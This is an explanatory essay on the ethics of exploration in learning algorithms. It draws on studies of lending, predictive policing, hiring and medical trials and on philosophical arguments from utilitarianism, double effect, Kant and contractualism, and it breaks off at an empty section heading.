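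Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa* describes a trial in which a lender took 787 rejected applicants who seemed potentially creditworthy and reconsidered a random selection of them. According to J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, the resulting loans were profitable, but much less so than loans to more creditworthy applicants. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Microlending* reports that borrowers had more food, kept their jobs more often and improved their credit ratings, but J-PAL also records an increase in stress. These are averages, and a borrower who can't repay may end up worse off than one who was refused.

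The lender may also lose little from exploration. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) finds that making 8% of decisions at random lowers the creditor's score by about 0.5%. That figure does not measure the effect on debtors.

If a court tests its predictions by releasing a defendant it would otherwise have jailed, the defendant gains time out of jail, but any extra crime harms people the algorithm makes no decision about. If a police department sends officers to a neighbourhood to measure crime there, residents may face more stops and surveillance, and the area the officers left may lose protection. Regret would not include these harms unless the designer had included them in the reward.

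A user of a recommender system usually risks only a dull article or a slow journey. But Bird, Barocas and colleagues warn in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that automated experiments raise more serious questions in transport and healthcare, which large populations depend on.

### Whether the person comes back

Suppose a driver's usual route takes 30 minutes. Another has a 40% chance of taking 20 minutes and a 60% chance of taking 40, so its expected time is 32 minutes. Trying it adds 2 minutes to the trip on average. If one trip is enough to learn how long the new route takes, and journey times don't change, the driver can expect to save an average of 4 minutes on every later trip, because there is a 40% chance that the new route is 10 minutes faster. A commuter can therefore expect to make up the lost time on the next trip, but a tourist who makes the trip only once has no chance to do so.

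Many models assume that everyone is like the tourist. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) describes research in which each person "lives" for a single period and so has no reason to explore. But real borrowers often come back. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) reports on a Nigerian lender that approved half of the 46,937 participants in a trial regardless of their credit scores. Anyone who repaid the first loan on time became eligible for more. Borrowers who did not repay on time lost that route to further credit, so those for whom the experiment went badly were less able to make up for it later.

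Regular users also benefit from one another's experiments, but not everyone contributes. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) studies how one party can explore less by learning from others' exploration, as a diner can by reading other people's restaurant ratings.

### Exploration as a cost imposed by future users

Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as an externality, a side effect that the presence of one party has on another. In their account, future users impose it on the present user, because only for their sake would an algorithm pass over the action that looks best now. (They also study externalities between groups, which are a separate matter.)

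In the running example, a patient with nobody after them would get the standard treatment. If thousands more are coming, the algorithm may give that patient the new one instead. The patient then loses 2 points, relative to the treatment that looked best, because of the patients who come later. The greedy rule removes this externality, but not the losses that come from not knowing which treatment is better.

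The description fits a patient treated once, or a tourist using a navigation app. Even there, "imposed" can mislead, since future patients make no decision and the algorithm's designers choose to act on their behalf. The description also leaves out what the present user gains from earlier users. A commuter who tries a new route partly benefits their own later journeys, and only the loss they don't recover is an externality.

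In lending, the lender pays for the test loan and later profits from better decisions. With bail, the defendant benefits, and people outside the system bear the harm. Raghavan and colleagues also assume that the system can serve every user its best content, which they distinguish from allocating scarce resources such as bank loans. If a bank can afford only a fixed number of loans, each test loan takes one away from an applicant who looked more likely to repay.

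## Who is harmed when an algorithm does not explore

A bank that refuses every loan it expects to lose money on avoids the cost of exploration, but some of the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Kannan and colleagues described exploration as sacrificing one person for others, but they also warn that a lack of exploration can lead to unfairness. The people harmed this way are hard to find because the bank has no record that it misjudged them.

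### Mistakes that never reach the records

Refused loans leave a gap in a bank's records that researchers call the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome that an algorithm predicts, and the bank's decision determines which applicants get one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that hospitals have the same problem, because they learn the final diagnosis only for patients who were sent for testing.

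*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records of 390,644 loan applications from 2012, of which 337,277 (86%) were rejected. None of the 180,903 applicants with a recorded credit score below 660 received a loan, so the data contain no direct evidence about whether any of them would have repaid.

Suppose a bank earns $300 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $700 on each default. It breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay, so it sets its cut-off there. Applicants come from two groups, and 80% of each group would repay. The bank has made 1,000 loans to group A, and 800 borrowers repaid. It has made only 20 loans to group B, and by bad luck 13 borrowers (65%) repaid. (A result at least this bad happens about 9% of the time.) The bank therefore lends to group A and rejects group B.

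The next year, 1,000 people from each group apply. The bank rejects everyone in group B, including 800 people who would have repaid, and gives up $100,000 in profit. Its estimate for group A stays close to 80%, and its estimate for group B stays at exactly 65% because it has no new loans to learn from. The loans it did make performed as expected, so the bank sees nothing wrong in its accounts and will do the same the year after. If it had overestimated group B instead, it would have lent to them and corrected its estimate from the results, as happens when the greedy rule overrates a treatment.

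Lending to 100 people from group B would almost certainly correct the mistake. The bank estimates that each loan would lose $50 on average, so it would expect the test to cost $5,000. If 80 of the 100 repay, group B's record rises to 93 out of 120, or 77.5%, which is above the cut-off. The test has about a 99% chance of raising the record to at least 70%.

Rejection can also stop applicants from improving their records. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a loan market in which approved applicants can raise their credit scores, while rejected applicants' scores stay the same.

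### Why a fixed cut-off can preserve an error

A real bank usually judges applicants by a credit score, and might hope to predict how low scorers would repay from how high scorers do. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, tested this idea using data on FICO scores, a common American credit score. They imagined a new bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid. The bank first lends only to people above some starting score. It then fits a model to their repayments and lends to anyone the model gives more than a 70% chance of repaying.

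When the starting score was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were "essentially useless", however much data the bank collected. More lenient starting scores could lead to nearly optimal decisions. The strict starting scores also produced equal acceptance rates for black and white applicants, so an auditor who relied only on this common test of fairness would have found no problem.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that retraining the model again and again may not help. Suppose the bank starts with a policy *π₀* that is stricter than the best policy, *π\**. At update *t*, the probability that the new policy accepts any kind of applicant whom the old one rejected is at most *δ_t*. Then

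$$\Pr[\pi_T \neq \pi^*] > 1 - \sum_{t=0}^{T} \delta_t$$

If each *δ_t* is 0.1%, the bank has a more than 89% chance of still missing the best policy after 100 updates. Many standard learning methods fit this description when they make no errors on their own data, because they change only in response to errors. This is an extreme case, since few banks predict the outcome of every loan correctly. A model that makes errors may lower its cut-off by extrapolating from the people it accepted, but the FICO example shows that the extrapolation can be badly wrong.

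Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Accepting people entirely at random would provide the best data, but they consider it unacceptable, since in a court it would mean "releasing defendants by a coin flip". In theory any probability above zero is enough, and the choice need not be random. The bank could accept every hundredth applicant below the cut-off, for example. It then has to weight the results, so if it accepts one low scorer in ten, each repayment or default among them counts ten times. A smaller probability makes the estimates noisier, because each result stands for more people.

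For lending, they suggest a version that always accepts people who look likely to repay and randomises only among the rest. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes a more cautious rule, under which the bank lends to a few applicants who fall below its cut-off but still meet a minimum standard. This limits the bank's losses, but the bank gets no repayment data on people below the minimum unless it later lowers that minimum.

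A little random exploration does not always remove the disadvantage. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, study an epsilon-greedy rule that explores less over time. The rule chooses between an option that always pays 0 and one that is equally likely to pay 1 or −1. The two are equally good on average, yet the rule eventually chooses the safe one almost always. After a run of bad results it rarely tries the risky option, so a pessimistic estimate lasts longer than an optimistic one. Haupt and Narayanan worry that lenders' algorithms could treat minority applicants with more variable credit histories in the same way. That would require the gains from repaid loans or the losses from defaults to vary in size, though. If every repaid loan earns the same amount and every default loses the same amount, two groups with the same repayment rate have equally variable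 returns.

In insurance, the people an algorithm ignores may be better off. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claims can fail to learn what fraud looks like. Exploring here means investigating some claimants who look honest, most of whom would presumably rather not be investigated.

### Effects that last beyond one decision

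A rejected borrower may still get a more expensive loan elsewhere. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models a mainstream bank and a subprime bank, which charges more. Only the bank that makes a loan sees whether the borrower repays. A group that the mainstream bank wrongly rejects could therefore repay subprime loans for years without changing the mainstream bank's estimate of that group's likelihood of repaying.

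Lending to people near the cut-off may also have benefits unrelated to learning. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) start from the fact that loans change borrowers. One person uses the money for training and earns more, while another ends up with a debt they can't manage. They compare lending policies that give different weights to the lender's losses and to fairness between groups, and evaluate each policy on the population it produces.

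One of their definitions of fairness aims to help the worst-off group and never lowers any group's acceptance rate. Under this definition, giving enough weight to fairness can also reduce the lender's losses, provided a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point would cost the lender less in future after getting a loan than after a rejection. This depends on how much repayment raises people's scores and how much default lowers them. In tests on FICO data, switching from policies that gave fairness only a small weight to fairer ones would have improved the lender's results, fairness or both, without making either worse.

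A lender can gain without its borrowers being better off. Valdrighi and colleagues find that if the lender's loss function counts errors in both directions, its results can improve because applicants have become less creditworthy.

### Police patrols and crime counts

Predictive policing programs use past crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers then record more crime in the places they patrol, and those records feed into the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation by other researchers in which PredPol, a commercial program, kept sending police back to the same parts of Oakland, regardless of the true rate of drug crime.

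To explain why, they use an urn containing balls of two colours, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day they draw a ball at random and send the only officer to the matching neighbourhood. They then return the ball to the urn, adding another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. The proportion of each colour is the program's estimate of the matching neighbourhood's share of crime.

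If the crime rates are equal, the split of patrols between the two neighbourhoods settles at a random value. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, including 90% of patrols in one neighbourhood and 10% in the other. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of patrols going to the second neighbourhood approaches 100%, although that neighbourhood has only 52% of the crime.

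Reports from residents reduce the problem, because they come in whether or not an officer is nearby. Let *w* be the weight of residents' reports in the data and 1 − *w* the weight of crimes that officers discover. If neighbourhood A has the lower crime rate, *λ_A*, its long-run share of patrols is

$$x = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}\,\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{w(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}{(1-w)(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)}$$

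With rates of 10% and 11%, neighbourhood A should get about 48% of patrols. If residents' reports have half the weight, it gets 46%. If they have 1% of the weight, it gets 9%.

If two neighbourhoods had equal crime rates, the program would learn this if a fair coin toss decided which one the officer visited each day. It does not learn this when past crime counts decide, even though the officer keeps visiting both, because it does not adjust for how often the officer visited each one. Ensign and colleagues propose adjusting the counts for the amount of policing, much as a bank would weight the results of its test loans. Chouldechova and Roth caution that this works only if the model correctly describes how crime, policing and arrests are related, which is often unknown. They add that most of these programs are proprietary, so it is unclear whether police forces really train them on arrest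 data.

### A test on job applications

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) asked whether an exploring algorithm could find good job candidates whom a firm overlooks. They obtained 88,666 applications for business and data analysis jobs at a large American company from January 2016 to April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their written applications, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

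Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the interviews from 2016 and 2017. Each algorithm then chose whom to interview from the 39,947 later applicants, with the same number of interviews as the recruiters had given, 2,275. One was greedy and picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other was a UCB rule, which gave an applicant with characteristics *x* the score

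$$\hat{E}[Y \mid x] + 1.96\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})'\,V^{-1}(x-\bar{x})}$$

The first term is the predicted chance of being hired. The second is an exploration bonus, which is larger for applicants whose education, work history and other characteristics differ more from those in the existing data. Neither algorithm had a target for diversity.

| | Recruiters | Greedy algorithm | UCB algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
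| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic applicants would have received about 96 interviews from the greedy algorithm, 214 from the recruiters and 553 from the UCB algorithm. Since the total number of interviews was fixed, other applicants would have received fewer under the UCB algorithm. Asian applicants' share of interviews fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43% under the UCB algorithm.

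The hiring figures for the two algorithms are estimates, because most of the people they selected never had an interview. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. First, they took the applicants who did have an interview and compared the half that the UCB algorithm ranked highest with the half that a model of the recruiters' choices ranked highest. Among applicants who were in only one of these halves, the company hired 17% of those ranked highly by the UCB algorithm and 6% of those ranked highly by the model.

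Next, they weighted the interviewed applicants to resemble everyone each algorithm would have chosen, which gave the 32% and 27% in the table. This method assumes that recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data, which is plausible because recruiters never met the applicants before deciding.

Li and colleagues used the last method to check that assumption. The company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, applicants who got past the strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they did not. The researchers then looked at applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. The company hired 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low scores, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

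The study gives good evidence that a greedy algorithm can shut out groups that an exploring one would select for interviews, but weaker evidence that the benefits of exploration outweigh its drawbacks. Neither algorithm visibly learned during the 16 months, partly because each could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had interviewed. The benefit of learning appeared in simulations. When Li and colleagues made Black applicants steadily more likely to succeed, the UCB algorithm detected the change much sooner than the greedy one. When they made minority applicants less likely to succeed, the UCB algorithm selected far fewer of them.

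Whether an applicant is hired also reflects the company's own judgement of quality, which may be biased. Some of the effect depended on giving the algorithm applicants' race, ethnicity and gender. Without that information, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still higher than under the recruiters.

### The objection from merit

An exploration bonus can lead an algorithm to interview the weaker of two candidates. Suppose one applicant has a familiar background, a predicted 30% chance of success and almost no bonus. Another has an unusual background, a predicted 25% chance and a bonus of 10 points. The UCB rule picks the second. If the first was the better candidate, that person lost the interview because the algorithm already had a lot of data on people like them.

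Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, propose a definition of fairness that forbids this. In each round, one applicant from each of *k* groups competes for a single place. Let *f_j(x_j)* be the true expected reward from choosing the applicant from group *j*, and *π_j* the probability that the algorithm chooses that person. The algorithm is fair if, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every round and every pair of applicants satisfies

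$$\pi_j > \pi_{j'} \quad \text{only if} \quad f_j(x_j) > f_{j'}(x_{j'})$$

The algorithm must not favour anyone over a person who is equally good or better, a requirement often called meritocratic fairness.

The definition rules out the greedy rule as well as the exploration bonus. Picking the first applicant because 30% is more than 25% is unfair if the second is actually better. Until the evidence shows which applicant is better, the algorithm has to give both the same chance. If applicants from groups A and B were competing for the same loan, the bank in the earlier example would violate this requirement by always choosing group A.

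Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, applies the rule when each group has a single unknown success rate. It calculates a confidence interval for each group, a range that very probably contains the true rate. Say these are 70–80% for group A, 62–72% for group B and 55–65% for group C. A and B overlap, so they might be equally good and must have equal chances. B and C also overlap, so all three groups must have equal chances, even though A is almost certainly better than C. FairBandits chooses at random among the group with the highest upper limit and all the groups connected to it by such a chain of overlaps. It permanently drops a group that is no longer connected.

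This makes learning slow. With two groups that repay at 80% and 70%, and *δ* at 5%, the intervals would separate only after about 9,000 loans. By then, the even split would have produced nearly 450 fewer repayments than lending only to the group that repays at 80%.

Ordinary UCB rules start to do well after a number of rounds proportional to *k*, the number of groups, but Joseph and colleagues prove that any fair algorithm can need a number proportional to *k*³. In their proof, the groups' success rates rise in steps of about 1/(3*k*), and neighbouring groups may be equal. Telling neighbours apart takes about *k*² results from a group, and until then the algorithm must give all *k* groups equal shares, so it needs about *k*³ rounds in total.

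When applicants have individual characteristics, how much fairness slows learning depends on how those characteristics determine the reward. If the relationship is linear, a fair algorithm can still learn reasonably fast. But suppose an applicant repays only if they meet every condition on some unknown list, such as having a degree and never having defaulted. The number of rounds a fair algorithm needs may then grow exponentially with the number of characteristics. A follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), extends the approach to employers who can hire several people at once, and again forbids favoring one applicant over another unless it is nearly certain that the first is better.

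Chouldechova and Roth doubt that the definition is practical, because it seems to need strong assumptions about how characteristics relate to outcomes. The definition also takes those outcomes as given. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* acknowledges that the definition allows a lender to favour one group if past injustice has made the other less likely to repay.

### Whether people who are never discovered have a complaint

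When the bank misjudges a creditworthy applicant from group B, neither the applicant nor the bank can know it. This makes it harder for the applicant to complain, but the complaint is no less serious. In the running medical example, exploration lowers a patient's chance of recovery by two percentage points. A wrongly rejected applicant loses an entire loan, and so do hundreds of others like them every year.

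One reply is that the bank acted on its best evidence and did not use anyone for the sake of others. That reply is more convincing in medicine, because a patient who receives the standard treatment when the new one is better has still received what looked best for that patient, whereas the bank rejected the applicant because that looked best for the bank. However, a bank does not owe every applicant a loan in the way that a doctor owes every patient the best care available.

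In lending, answering the complaint need not wrong anyone else, provided the bank pays for the test and the borrowers can cope if they default. In hiring, interviewing an unfamiliar candidate may mean not interviewing someone else. That person also has a complaint, but usually a weaker one, because employers have plenty of evidence about people like them and they can expect to do well elsewhere. The unfamiliar candidate may face the same untested estimate at one employer after another. Li and colleagues cite a finding that 60% of the Fortune 100 use a single hiring analytics firm. In bail decisions, a wrongly jailed defendant has a stronger complaint than any job applicant, but testing the court's predictions could expose other people to violence.

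The complaint is strongest when testing the estimate would have been cheap. The bank in the example could have tested its estimate at an expected cost of $5,000, but instead it turned away 800 creditworthy people a year. It can't excuse those rejections by saying it didn't know, because it could afford to find out.

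## Is it wrong to give one person a worse prospect for the sake of later people?

In May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon on HMS Salisbury, chose twelve sailors with scurvy and tried six remedies on them, two sailors to each. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered within a week. Two others drank sea water. Lind thought sea water was a bad idea, but gave it to them to test that opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* asks whether Lind sacrificed these two patients for the benefit of others.

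Someone can accept that refusing to explore also harms people and still think that Lind had no right to do this. Their objection has three premises:

1. Exploring gives this person a worse prospect than another available action would.
2. The only reason for doing so is the benefit to other people.
3. It is wrong to give someone a worse prospect only for other people's benefit, unless that person has agreed to it.

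If all three are true, it is wrong to explore on anyone who has not agreed.

### When exploring is not a sacrifice

The first premise is true by definition if we compare exploring with the action that looks best, but it can be false under other comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes absolute net risks, where the possible benefit to the patient does not justify the risk, from relative net risks, where the benefit does justify the risk but a better option is available. Drawing blood purely for laboratory work poses an absolute net risk. The new treatment in the running example poses only a relative net risk, because a patient with no other option would welcome a 48% chance of recovery.

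That is a poor excuse for a doctor who could have given the patient a treatment with a 50% chance of success. It is a better excuse for a lender, because a test loan gives most applicants something they wanted and would not otherwise have got. The first premise is also false for a patient who has not been helped by any standard treatment. An untried drug may then be the patient's best remaining prospect, in which case giving it is exploitation in the technical sense.

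The second premise is false when the person given the worse prospect also benefits enough from what is learned, like the commuter who tries a new route and then uses it for years. So the objection applies to fewer people than it first seems to. It still applies to, for example, a patient who needs a single course of treatment and could have had one that looked better. For that patient the first two premises are true, and the argument depends on the third.

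### Adding up gains and losses

Utilitarians reject the third premise. They think the right policy is the one with the greatest expected total of well-being, whoever receives it. In the running example, trying the new treatment on the first 100 patients lowers the expected number of recoveries among them by two but raises it by about 370 among all 10,000. A utilitarian would add that refusing to explore is also a choice to give some people a worse prospect, in this case the 9,900 later patients.

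Utilitarians can still favour limits on exploration. If patients suspected that their doctors were experimenting on them, some might stay away from hospital, and more people could die as a result than the experiments saved.

Critics reply that adding up gains and losses ignores what John Rawls called the separateness of persons. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis, who points out that if two people in a room each have a toothache, we can say that the room contains twice as much pain, but nobody in it feels that double pain. Rüger also describes a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing some number of other people a mild headache. If the number is large enough, a utilitarian, who adds up the harms, has to prevent the headaches. Most people would save Ann, because nobody with a headache stands to lose nearly as much.

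Exploration can impose grave losses on a few people to give many others trivial benefits. For example, a company might test a skin cream that occasionally kills so that millions of later customers can avoid a rash. But in the running example, the early and later patients have the same disease and stand to lose the same thing. The separateness of persons is a good reason not to let many trivial benefits outweigh one grave loss, but it does not explain why it would be wrong to lower one patient's chance of recovery by two percentage points when each later patient gains more than that.

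### Using a patient to find something out

The third premise may instead rest on the idea that the hospital is using the early patient. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that using people is often harmless. Customers use waiters to get a meal, and waiters use customers to get tips. We need a way to distinguish harmful use from harmless use, and from harm that doesn't involve using anyone.

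The doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two pilots. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, so only the terror bomber's plan depends on their deaths.

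By this standard, exploration looks fairly innocent, because a learner does not need the outcome to be bad. The doctors learn something whether or not the first patient recovers on the new treatment, and they would prefer a recovery. The patient's lower prospect doesn't help them either. They need someone to take the untested treatment, and they would prefer it to look more promising.

But this defence justifies too much. A researcher who infects prisoners with a virus to see how the disease develops could also say that only the infection was necessary and the suffering was a by-product. McMahan (1994) makes the general point in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that if agents intend only what their plans strictly require, the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive".

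Quinn (1989) tried to solve this in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* by drawing the distinction differently. In Quinn's view, a harm is more troubling when it results from an agent deliberately involving the victim in something to further a purpose through that involvement, even if the harm itself isn't useful. Suppose a hospital moves its best nurse to a busier ward, which lowers one patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 48%. The move would have worked just as well if that patient had never fallen ill. But exploration can't work without a patient to learn from, so it counts as the more troubling kind of harm. Quinn thinks such choices wrongly presume that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

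Quinn did not think they were always wrong, but he thought they needed a larger benefit to justify them than the same harm would need as a side effect. An expected gain of 370 recoveries for a loss of two may well be large enough. McMahan criticises Quinn's version too, but even if it is right, it does not rule out exploration in general.

Kant forbids treating people *merely* as a means, and one of his remarks suggests that we do this when the other person cannot share our purpose. An early patient could share the hospital's purpose, since most people want medicine to improve. On Christine Korsgaard's stricter reading of Kant, people cannot share a purpose if we prevent them from choosing whether to contribute to it. A patient who does not know that an algorithm is exploring has no such choice.

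The Stanford Encyclopedia tests this reading with a case in which young men lost on a mountain secretly follow an experienced hiker down, so the hiker never gets to choose whether to help them. It seems harsh to call that wrong, but the men don't change the hiker's usual path. A hospital does something similar when it studies the records of patients who received the best-looking treatment. Exploring is more like turning a signpost so that the hiker takes an unfamiliar path, then watching where it leads. The hiker could reasonably object to that even if both paths turned out to be safe.

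*Toward a "Richer Bioethics"* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2002) discusses the philosopher Hans Jonas's classic essay on experiments with human subjects. Jonas thought the main problem was making someone a passive thing, a mere sample that stands for others, whereas even a conscripted soldier still acts. He thought the word "means" missed this problem, since people serve as means in all kinds of social settings.

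Jonas did not think that consent alone solved this. He wanted researchers to recruit first from the people best able to understand the research and share its purpose, beginning with scientists themselves, and not to use patients in research unrelated to their illness. Gilbert Meilaender, a member of the council, explained that researchers are otherwise tempted to use whoever is convenient, and "nobody is handier than the desperate man".

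A bandit algorithm chooses its subjects roughly as Jonas feared, because it explores on whoever arrives next, whether or not that person cares about the research. It satisfies one of his conditions, since its patients have the disease under study. But his argument also relied on the claim that medical progress is optional. He thought society may demand sacrifices to avert a disaster, but that medical research is closer to promoting a good. That claim is hard to defend to a later patient who has the same disease as the early one and fails to recover because the hospital never tested a better treatment.

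### Not knowing one's place in the queue

Another defence of exploration appeals to the early patient's own interests, as they stood before the patient knew when they would need treatment. Imagine someone who will be one of the hospital's 10,000 patients but does not know which. If the hospital could learn which treatment was better at no cost, this person's chance of recovery would be

$$0.4 \times 60\% + 0.6 \times 50\% = 54\%$$

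The trial on the first 100 patients lowers this only slightly. The table also shows what happens if the new treatment is initially less promising.

| Chance of recovery | New treatment has a 40% chance of being better | New treatment has a 20% chance of being better |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, if the hospital explores | 48% | 44% |
| Later patients, if the hospital explores | 53.8% | 51.8% |
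| Someone who does not know their place | 53.7% | 51.7% |
| Everyone, if the hospital never explores | 50% | 50% |

In both cases, someone who did not know which patient they would be, and who cared only about their own recovery, would want the hospital to explore. Endörfer (2025) reports in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that Aaron James gives a similar defense of letting ambulances break traffic rules. Speeding ambulances make the roads a little more dangerous for all of us, but each of us has a good chance of needing one.

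Johann Frick develops the argument with an imaginary epidemic that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99, compared with 8 for the safer one. About a thousand children will die if they all get the riskier vaccine. Rüger rejects the argument in the end but admits that it is seductive, because we could still tell every child that "we did what was in your own best interest".

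A child who dies after receiving the riskier vaccine still got the option that was best for that child on the evidence at the time. The hospital can't say this to its first patient, because it knowingly gave that patient a 48% chance when a 50% chance was available.

The hospital could say something close to this if the patient really had once been uncertain. A health service might decide years in advance to adopt a policy of exploring, when nobody knows who will fall ill or when. The policy would then improve everyone's prospects, as the ambulance rule does. But someone who is already ill when the hospital switches the algorithm on never had a 54% chance. The hospital can tell this patient only that they would have agreed to the policy if they had not known their place in the queue.

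### Once people know their place

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, have argued at length about whether such a justification succeeds. They hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally, so a group can't add its members' complaints together. It is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

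Ex ante contractualists measure burdens by people's prospects, so a 1% risk of death counts for one hundredth as much as certain death. Ex post contractualists measure them by the outcomes a policy can be expected to produce. If a policy is almost certain to kill someone, that person's complaint has the full weight of a death, even though nobody knows yet who it will be. Scanlon originally took the ex post view and later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's work.

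One of Scanlon's original reasons is a problem for the queue argument. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) describes a rule that forces a few randomly chosen people into painful and dangerous medical experiments. Each person would probably benefit from the discoveries and probably not be picked, so the rule might improve everyone's prospects. Yet hardly anyone thinks it is acceptable.

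Sophia Reibetanz Moreau objects that it should not matter whether we know who the victim is. In her example, a hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains a hidden mine, and one of them is certain to step on it. You could remove the mine, but you would catch pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of suffering it. An ex ante contractualist would therefore count each labourer's complaint as a tenth of yours and allow you to leave the mine in place.

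Rüger makes the same point with a villain who holds 26 hostages in separate boxes. The villain will either kill the person in the last box or slightly disfigure the other 25, leaving each of them at 9.5 on a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists agree that you must save her. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage then has an expected level of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, if the villain kills the person in the last box, and about 9.52 if he disfigures the others. An ex ante contractualist must now let the person in the last box die. Rüger can't see why opaque boxes should make this difference. A hospital could hide patients' places in the queue from everyone, but that would not obviously give the first patient less to complain about.

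The ex post view seems to forbid too much. Pieces occasionally fall off aircraft and injure people on the ground. Nobody who gives up flying loses as much as someone who loses an arm to falling debris, so ex post contractualists seem to have to ban flying.

Frick answers the example of forced experiments by requiring a policy to be justifiable to each person at every stage. A policy of forced experiments fails this requirement when researchers start experimenting on an unwilling subject. But the requirement also weakens the queue argument, because the hospital has to justify the new treatment to the first patient at the time of treatment, when everyone knows this patient is first.

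The hospital may be able to do that another way, by comparing complaints one at a time. Each early patient loses two percentage points if the hospital explores, while each later patient loses 3.8 if it never does. The strongest individual complaint is therefore against refusing to explore, so an ex ante contractualist can favour exploring without adding up different people's losses.

The answer depends on how promising the new treatment is. If *p* is the probability that it is better, each early patient loses 10 − 20*p* percentage points and each later patient gains about 10*p*. The loss and the gain are equal when *p* is one third. At 20%, each early patient loses 6 points and each later patient gains only about 1.8. Someone who did not know their place in the order would still choose exploration, but a patient who knew they were early could reasonably reject it.

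The comparison also assumes that we judge the policy as a whole. The 100 early results together give each later patient 3.8 points, so each result contributes about 0.04 on average. If the hospital had to justify every treatment decision separately, an early patient's loss of 2 points would outweigh that gain, and the trial could never begin. Suikkanen emphasises that contractualists assess general principles, which cover many decisions. That supports judging the trial as a whole, while Frick's requirement seems to support judging each decision separately.

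Frick accepts that the number of people affected sometimes matters. In one of his examples, a mining company can rescue a trapped miner or spend the money on safety, which would cut each future miner's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 100 future miners, Frick would rescue the trapped one, who has the strongest individual claim. With 1,000, the safety work would save about 20 lives, and Frick thinks the total loss of life then becomes a separate reason to choose it. The same reasoning could justify exploring when the new treatment has only a 20% chance of being better, since the hospital could still expect about 170 more recoveries. Rüger replies that if contractualists can turn to other principles whenever they dislike what their theory implies, the theory does little to determine what is right.

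Ex post contractualists may also accept exploration in the running example. An early patient who would have recovered on the standard treatment can complain about the trial, and a later patient who would have recovered on the new one can complain if there is no trial. Both lose a recovery, so their complaints are equally strong. Endörfer suggests breaking such ties by the number of people affected. On this view, ambulances should be allowed to speed if speeding kills one person but driving slowly would let two die. Exploration is likewise acceptable in the running example, because it is expected to lead to more recoveries. An ex post contractualist would still reject the deadly skin cream, because a rash is not comparable to a death.

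Two proposals try to improve on both views. Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but lets people complain about risks as well as harms. On this view, you have a complaint if someone plays Russian roulette with you, even if the gun does not fire. An early patient who recovers could likewise object to having had a lower chance of recovery. But Suikkanen leaves open how much a risk should weigh against an actual harm, so the proposal can be compatible with very different verdicts.

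*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* keeps the ex ante view but replaces the decision-maker's uncertainty with objective risk. The 48% figure reflects the doctors' ignorance, since the new treatment works for either 60% or 40% of patients. If those rates are the objective risks, the first patient has either no complaint or one worth 10 percentage points, and the doctors could not find out which without exploring.

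### What patients owe to earlier patients

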